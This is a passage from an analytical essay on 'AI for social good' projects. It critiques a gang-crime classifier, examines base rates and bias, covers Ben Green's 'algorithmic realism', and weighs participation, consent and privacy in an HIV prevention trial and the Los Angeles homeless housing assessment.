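The new network reached 0.916 with the real narrative, but a narrative can reveal the answer. The paper's only example ends by stating that the arrested suspects are gang members.

### How often a flag would be right

The team tested the classifier on equal numbers of gang-labeled and other crimes. In reality, only 11.8% of robberies in 2016 had the gang label, and balanced test sets can make such a tool look far more reliable than it would be in use. Suppose a tool correctly flags 80% of gang crimes and correctly clears 80% of the rest. If *g* is the share of crimes that are gang-related, the share of flags that are right is:

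0.8*g* / (0.8*g* + 0.2(1 − *g*))

On a balanced set, *g* is 0.5 and 80% of the flags are right. Applied to the 10,283 robberies of 2016, the same tool would flag 970 of the 1,213 with the gang label, but also 1,814 of the 9,070 without it, so only about 35% of its flags would be right. For homicides, 58% of which had the label that year, about 85% would be right. The 80% rates are illustrative, but the problem is general. AUROC does not depend on how common gang crimes are, so a police department cannot tell from a good AUROC how many of its flags would be false.

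Even a correct flag means only that the software agrees with the officers' labels. As the computer scientist Christo Wilson told The Verge, if those labels are biased, the algorithm will reproduce the bias. The concern was reasonable because a 2016 state audit of CalGang, California's gang database, had found rampant errors and unsupported claims of gang membership. Wilson also pointed out that the team had not checked whether its errors fell more heavily on some racial groups, though methods for doing so were well known. Another critic, the engineer Micha Gorelick, objected most to the gang territories, which came from a 2009 map. He argued that in a city as segregated as Los Angeles, judging a crime by its neighborhood builds in racial bias. Brantingham replied that the map was the latest he could get and that territories move less than people think.

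### The reaction and the authors' answers

At the conference, audience members asked about side effects. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, thought the work was almost certainly well-intended but wondered whether the team had considered what else it might lead to, according to Futurism's *New Crime-Predicting AI May Be Prone to Bias Just Like Humans*. Hau Chan, a co-author, said that as a researcher he did not know the appropriate answer. Early news reports misquoted him as saying "I'm just an engineer", a transcription error that The Verge later corrected. Green's essay uses those words as the heading for an attitude he criticizes but does not attribute them to Chan.

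Brantingham defended the work as careful basic research, done long before any thought of use in the field. Tambe said it improved understanding of the subject, which would help the center do social good. Their answer is reasonable up to a point, since publishing a preliminary paper doesn't give anyone a gang label. But Seo and colleagues had written about practical applications and real-time models for dealing with gang violence. They hoped to free officers' time for other work but did not say how to protect people from false labels. In California, a gang label can bring extra charges, a longer sentence or a court order restricting whom a person may meet. The Pentagon's Minerva program, which funds social research for the military, was giving the wider project about $1.2 million over three years.

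There is no sign that any police department used the classifier. The Los Angeles police later dropped other crime-prediction programs after public protest, but their replacement had many of the same flaws (Bhuiyan 2021, *LAPD Ended Predictive Policing Programs amid Public Outcry*). The case against the classifier therefore concerns a risk that its authors took too lightly. The project also supports Green's point about definitions, because a center for social good had no evident rule for excluding it. But "emblematic" goes too far if the word means typical, because most of the center's work concerned subjects such as homelessness, health and conservation.

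Green had also co-written a 2017 paper on predicting who would be shot in Chicago, which Seo and colleagues cited as related work. In his essay, he presents such projects as a better model when researchers intend them for community groups and social services and keep them away from the police. He later admitted that these intentions were not enough, because police departments were using similar systems to arrest people at risk instead of supporting them.

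### The critique of company programs

Jared Moore, who taught computing ethics at the University of Washington, took up Green's criticism of CAIS in a 2019 VentureBeat opinion article, *No, AI is not for social good*. He argued that the center's gang and counterterrorism projects upheld the status quo and that the "AI for social good" label hid their politics. He also faulted Facebook, Google and Microsoft for marketing their own projects under the same label without explaining what made them good, as if working on health or energy were enough.

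Moore had his own connection to these programs. He had spent part of that year at the Wadhwani Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Mumbai, which won one of Google's AI Impact Challenge grants for a tool to help small farmers identify crop pests. He disclosed this in the article and said he was confident that the work was good, but like the companies, he did not define "good" there. He asked only that developers say what they mean by the word and let others argue with it.

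Scholars have made the harsher charge of "ethics-washing". Green draws on several of them to argue that technology companies talk about ethics to fend off regulation. An essay published by the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI's effects on society, cites a count of 214 "responsible AI" initiatives from companies, governments, charities and universities, and notes that they generally aim to highlight AI's benefits. Applied to social-good programs, the charge would be that a company earns goodwill by helping farmers and mothers while its main business escapes scrutiny.

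That may well be part of the motive, but it does not settle whether a project helps anyone. Google's researchers in India published their two unsuccessful trials, which a company seeking only publicity would have withheld, although their later review left them out. The scholarship Green cites is about ethics codes and principles. To extend it to grants and field projects, critics would need to show that these made regulators or journalists treat the company more leniently. Another suspicion is that companies use charities to gather data. To judge that, one would need to know who keeps the records when a project ends and what else the company is allowed to do with them.

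### Help now, and Green's later method

People need help now, and that gives builders a strong reply to Green. A homeless teenager should not have to wait for a better housing system before someone encourages them to take an HIV test. Green concedes much of this. He writes that reformist reforms have value under the right conditions, and that accepting a system's basic structure may sometimes be correct if people have debated it first.

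The remaining dispute is over how much a team must show before it goes ahead. That should depend on who would be harmed by a mistake. An unnecessary call to a new mother wastes a few minutes, while a false gang label can lead to years in prison. Green says too little about this difference in his essay. The appeal to urgent need is much more convincing for the calls than for the classifier, since nobody showed that faster gang labels would help the people living with gang violence.

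In his book *Algorithmic Realism*, which MIT Press published in October 2026, Green tries to explain how researchers should work instead. Green (2026) recalls in *Ben Green on Algorithmic Realism* that fellow data scientists had accepted his criticisms but kept asking how to act on them. He describes himself as optimistic again, though more cautious than when he started. He now criticizes the habits of data science as a whole, above all "algorithmic formalism", the practice of judging algorithms by mathematical properties such as accuracy. Under "algorithmic realism", researchers would judge algorithms by their effects in the world.

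In the usual workflow, a data scientist starts by turning a problem into a prediction task. Green's slides for a talk also called *Algorithmic Realism* put several steps first: identifying a troubling situation, diagnosing its causes, developing strategies for reform, and only then asking whether data science has a role. After the model is built, Green's workflow continues with measuring its effects and, in the book, eventually retiring it.

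Much of this comes from his own failures. After college, Green joined a summer program in data science for social good and helped build a tool to show Memphis which run-down properties needed investment. He told Hendrix (2026), in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, that the tool stopped working soon after the handover because the city had no staff to maintain it. The city also lacked the money to renovate or demolish the properties.

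A project in Boston went better, according to Guillaud's review *Pour un réalisme algorithmique* (2026). The ambulance service wanted faster response times, and the obvious task for a data scientist was to work out where to station the ambulances. Green found in the data that many calls came from people who needed social services more than emergency medicine, often because they were homeless or had addictions or mental illness. These calls clustered in a few neighborhoods in the late afternoon and early evening. He and the service proposed a community assistance team, which gave these callers better care and freed ambulances for emergencies.

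The Boston case is a good example of a non-technical reform that took data analysis to find and that a narrower project would have missed. But it is only one success, chosen by the method's inventor. Green himself holds that results in practice are the final test. To meet that standard, he would need evidence that teams who follow his workflow do more good than teams who don't, and a handful of cases from his own career cannot provide it.

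## Paternalism and the use of data about vulnerable people

Even Green's method does not settle who defines the problem. In Boston, he and the ambulance service used call records to work out what callers needed. Critics call it paternalism when experts decide what is good for people who have no real say, and they object even when the experts are right. Experts also need information about the people they want to help, and a homeless person can hardly refuse to answer questions from the agency that allocates housing.

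### Who decides what the problem is

Critics call social-good projects paternalistic on the grounds that researchers and their partners choose the goal before the people affected hear of it, and those people can then only accept or refuse the help. Paternalism usually means overriding someone's choice for their own good, as a seat belt law does, but these projects seldom force anything on anyone.

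The HIV project in Los Angeles is a mild case of paternalism. *Clinical trial of an AI-augmented intervention for HIV prevention* (Wilder, Onasch-Vera et al., 2020) reports that the idea of choosing peer leaders by algorithm came from talks between the team's computer scientists and social workers. The paper recommends this approach because researchers who start with a favorite technique and look for a use for it are less likely to succeed. But if the team had asked homeless youth what their most urgent problem was, many might have said housing or money. The team could reply that HIV is dangerous whether or not young people put it first. Between 2% and 11% of homeless youth have the virus, up to ten times the rate among youth with stable housing, and people can underestimate such a risk.

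Experts therefore have something to contribute, but a social problem can usually be defined in more than one way. In *AI for the Common Good?!*, the computer scientist Berendt (2018) uses "the drug problem" as an example. It could mean that people use drugs, that users commit crimes, or that users die early, and each definition leads to a different project. A police force focused on the crimes might want software to plan its patrols. Researchers in Scotland focused on the deaths and found in their data that addicts were especially at risk of a fatal overdose just after leaving prison. The response was to hand out emergency kits with an antidote, and deaths fell.

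According to USC CAIS, Rice has said that "the sky is the limit" once researchers start formalizing social problems as math problems. Berendt agrees that formalizing problems gives engineering its power, but warns that it usually rests on the assumptions of one or a few parties and that everyone later forgets the alternatives.

Berendt read 99 papers, abstracts and slide decks from four social-good venues to find out whether researchers consider whose version of a problem they are using. Fifteen came from the 2017 Stanford symposium that CAIS researchers helped organize. The large majority of the 99 took their problem from an outside partner, such as a city council or a health agency, which usually supplied the data as well. Only one described a process in which several stakeholders defined the computing problem. Researchers who need a partner's data have a reason not to question the partner's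 view of the problem.

Berendt calls her review exploratory. More than half of the documents came from a United Nations summit, mostly as slides with little detail. Some teams may have consulted people without mentioning it, so the review is good evidence that researchers did not feel obliged to report consultation, but weaker evidence that they consulted no one.

*Whose Good, Whose Place?* (Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles, 2026) surveyed 112 papers on AI agents for social good, meaning systems that plan, monitor or act toward a goal. Of these papers, 73% named no place where the system would operate. Another 16 papers claimed a broad or global scope, and 14 named a particular country, city, region or population. None of those 14 was among the 47 papers on institutions and social policy, where local law and politics matter most. Only 25% of the 112 papers reported any real-world test, and five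 described a system in use in the field.

The survey covered only titles and abstracts, so it missed any city named only in the body of a paper. Naming a place is also a crude sign of accountability, because a team can name a city without consulting anyone there. But a team that has not decided where its system will be used cannot have consulted the people it will affect.

The choice of subjects is uneven too. In *Beyond Good Intentions*, Gonzalez, Jin and colleagues (2023) judged that 592 of 5,000 randomly sampled papers on language technology served a social good. About a third of these concerned health, and none concerned poverty or hunger. This does not prove neglect, since language software may be less useful for relieving hunger than for health care. But it fits the earlier finding by Shi and colleagues that researchers tend to work where usable data exists.

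### What participation costs and what it changes

*How to Design AI for Social Good* (2020), by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and three colleagues, offers one answer to the charge of paternalism, a list of seven factors for designers to follow. Designers should test a system in small steps against requirements it could fail, and guard against people gaming the data it relies on. They should protect privacy and obtain consent, remove irrelevant, bias-carrying traits from the data, and leave people free to decide what things mean to them. They should consult users about how the system intervenes, respect their right to ignore it, and explain its workings and purpose in terms they understand.

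Most of the checklist takes time to follow. Testing in small steps delays the benefits, and a system that people are free to ignore will show smaller effects. The checklist also applies mainly after someone has picked the goal, so a team could satisfy all seven factors while working on a problem that matters little to the people concerned.

*Envisioning Communities* (2021), by Elizabeth Bondi and three colleagues at Harvard, proposed involving communities earlier. Bondi was a doctoral student of Tambe's, so the proposal came from among the people building these systems. It draws on the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who judge a policy by what it enables people to do and be. Community members would help decide which of these abilities matter most, and would stay involved from the choice of problem to the evaluation.

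Researchers would then have to spend months talking before they wrote any code, pay people for their time, and accept that a community might want something other than AI. They would also have to decide who speaks for the community. People with the time and confidence to sit on a board may not be typical of those who sleep outside. Berendt suggests a less demanding exercise called "ethics pen-testing", in which outsiders, including people from affected groups, look for flaws in a design, as hired hackers do with a computer network. She admits that critics and designers may disagree about what counts as a failure, which rarely happens with network security.

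Nobody appears to have compared similar projects with and without participation, so there is no direct evidence that participation leads to better results. In one of the best-documented cases, CAIS researchers spent 2020 to 2023 redesigning the questionnaire that Los Angeles used to rank homeless adults for housing. They worked with a 20-member advisory board, and 73% of its members had been homeless, according to USC CAIS's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023).

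The board helped choose what the new scores should predict, and it rewrote questions that members found confusing or painful. The researchers' algorithm had kept only nine questions. The board and a second group of officials and funders thought this left out important parts of people's lives, and the final version has 19. The added questions made no meaningful difference to accuracy or fairness. Participation can lead to more data collection, as it did here. After the first pilot, the community partners also had the team interview more Black, older and transgender clients. There is no evidence yet on whether this participation changed who gets a home.

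### Consent in the HIV trial

The HIV researchers worked at drop-in centers where homeless youth came for food, clothing and help from case managers. They asked the youth about their sex lives and their friends. A university ethics board approved the study, and every participant gave informed consent. Participants filled in the surveys themselves on a tablet and were guaranteed anonymity. Peer leaders earned $60 for the training and $20 for each check-in, money that is hard to turn down for someone sleeping on the street. Nine youth did say no in the first pilot, mostly over its use of Facebook, which is the best sign that youth could refuse.

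The team later stopped using Facebook because of the quality of the data, according to Wilder and colleagues. Some youth did not use the site, and many who did were not connected there to the people they spent time with at the center. Social workers asked about friendships in person instead. CHANGE needs interviews with only a sample of youth, so fewer had to name their friends. But individual consent cannot fully cover this kind of data, because a youth whom someone else names has not agreed to be named.

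A community advisory board of researchers and representatives from each drop-in center met regularly. The researchers used the meetings to report progress, explain their methods and share information useful to the centers. This gave the centers a voice, but it fell far short of letting youth help decide what to study.

Youth were much more willing to name their friends when researchers told them that a computer program would use the answers to choose peer leaders. This was an impression from fieldwork, without figures or random assignment, so interviewers' greater experience could explain some of the difference. Wilder and colleagues nonetheless play down explainability, one of Floridi's factors, and argue that an algorithm can be complicated inside if it is simple to use. Their argument is compatible with the fieldwork, because the youth needed to know only what the program was for, not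 how its mathematics worked.

Trust also depended on the social workers, who had offered services at these centers for ten years, and downloading the software will not give an agency that history.

### The Los Angeles housing questionnaire

Homeless adults in Los Angeles who refuse the housing questionnaire may lose their chance of a home, whereas youth who refused to join the HIV study gave up little. Since 2012 the federal housing department has required communities it funds to assess homeless people in a standard way and put the most vulnerable first. Los Angeles chose a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, whose adult version had 35 questions on subjects such as health, drug use and trouble with the law. A higher score meant a higher priority.

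The political scientist Virginia Eubanks criticized this system in her book *Automating Inequality* (2018). She had met homeless people who had answered deeply personal questions and were still waiting for a home. Their answers went into a database shared among well over a hundred organizations, and federal rules let the police obtain some of the information without a warrant. Eubanks argued that poor people were submitting to surveillance in return for only a chance of help. Completed assessments also remained accessible after the forms changed, according to the LA County Department of Public Health's *Coordinated Entry Updates in HMIS*.

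Others suspected that the scores were unfair to Black people, who made up 9% of the population of Los Angeles but 30% of its homeless people in 2022. A committee on Black homelessness called for research in 2018, which led to the CAIS project. The researchers worked with the California Policy Lab at UCLA to match 71,747 completed questionnaires to county records. They counted people as vulnerable if, within two years, they died, needed emergency or hospital care at a county facility, had a mental health crisis, were diagnosed with addiction, or were in jail or on probation.

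The old scores had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. To measure bias, the team calculated for each racial group:

E[1 − *p* | *Y* = 1]

Here *p* is the predicted probability that a person will suffer one of these events, and *Y* = 1 means that the person did. The result is the average shortfall in predicted risk among people who suffered an event. For White clients in this group, the shortfall was 54%, so their average predicted risk was 46%. It was 5.9 percentage points larger for Black clients, which puts their average predicted risk at about 40%, and 3.2 points larger for Latino clients. Black and Latino clients in this group were therefore more likely than White clients to be too low on the list.

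The researchers used an algorithm to choose new weights for the questions. The most accurate version reached an AUROC of 0.64 but still favored White clients. Correcting for this lowered the AUROC to 0.60 and cut the gaps to 0.7 points for Black clients and 0.2 for Latino clients. Of the highest-scoring tenth of people, 57% later suffered one of the events, compared with 49% under the old scoring.

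These figures come from answers to the old questions. The team then reworded most of the questions and did not keep clients' answers from the pilot, so the accuracy of the new wording is unknown. The pilot tested only whether people accepted the form. Of 49 clients, 98% were comfortable with the process, and 55% of the 30 who remembered the old version preferred the new one. But clients received the form from their own case managers, and their answers did not affect who got housing.

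County records are also an imperfect measure of vulnerability. They make a sick person who avoids hospitals look safe and someone the police often arrest look vulnerable. On the new form, being detained for more than 24 hours in the past six months adds five points, while most other answers add one. Biased policing could therefore move a person up the housing list, whereas a false gang label could only hurt the person labeled. Equally needy people who stay out of the records end up lower on the list.

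The form still asks whether people sell their medication, and assures them that a "yes" will bring no punishment or negative consequences. Whether agencies can keep that promise depends on who sees the answers. The project did little to answer Eubanks on this point, because its three goals concerned the questions, the interviews and the use of the scores.

Los Angeles has adopted the redesign. LA County HSH's *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* (2026) invited staff to April sessions on the 19-question form, which replaces the old one for adults. No results since its adoption appear to be public.

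On October 26, 2026, members of the region's homelessness coalition voted to move the database and the ranking system from the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority to the county. MyNewsLA's *LA Region Homeless Entity Awards LA County as Data Lead* (2026) reports that the city had wanted to run both to have more say over who gets placed in its housing. The city backed the county after the two governments agreed on data sharing.

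### When better ranking helps

Builders of these systems can reply that scarce homes have to be rationed with or without data. Before Los Angeles had a shared system, nobody kept an up-to-date list of who was homeless and who should come first, according to Home For Good's *Coordinated Entry System*. A home could go to whoever found the right agency or impressed a case manager. USC CAIS suggests that even the old questionnaire may have been better than human judgment alone, though the researchers did not test this. They could measure the racial gap only because Los Angeles had kept the scores, and favoritism is much harder to prove without such records.

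This reply works well against hidden discretion, but less well against a simple public rule. King County, which includes Seattle, has ranked people by how long they have been homeless. Anyone can understand that rule, and it requires very little private information, but a gravely ill person who lost their home last month has to wait. KCRHA's *Assessment Pilot Workgroup Updates* (2025) describes plans to switch to an assessment, after a review of four alternatives to the VI-SPDAT.

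A long, intrusive questionnaire is justified only if it finds people in danger much better than a simple rule would. The Los Angeles redesign, with an AUROC of 0.60, is only modestly better than guessing. The CAIS researchers reached 0.83 with a model that also used people's past contacts with health, welfare and justice agencies. Such a model could rank people far better and might spare them some painful questions, but agencies would have to pool even more of their records. Better design cannot remove this conflict between accuracy and privacy.

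No ranking can make up for a shortage of homes. Suppose 1,000 people are waiting for 100 homes, and officials assign them strictly by score. Based on the CAIS figures, 57 homes would go to people heading for a crisis, compared with 49 under the old scoring. The new scoring would help eight more people who badly need a home, at little cost, but under either system 900 people would remain homeless unless more homes became available.

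The Coalition on Homelessness, an advocacy group, says in *A New Coordinated Entry* (2022) that the number of available homes in San Francisco determines how many people the city treats as worst off. USC CAIS also warned that a better assessment "does not create more housing resources". *$496M homeless services budget gets green light* (Barajas, 2026) reported that the annual homeless count in Los Angeles rose again in 2026.

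Better ranking is the right remedy when homes go to the wrong people or stand empty because nobody can match them to a tenant. But when ten people are waiting for every home, most will disclose private information without getting a home. Berendt recommends collecting no more personal data than a task needs. Los Angeles could apply this by ranking people on the nine questions the algorithm kept, and asking the other ten only when a home is likely to be available.
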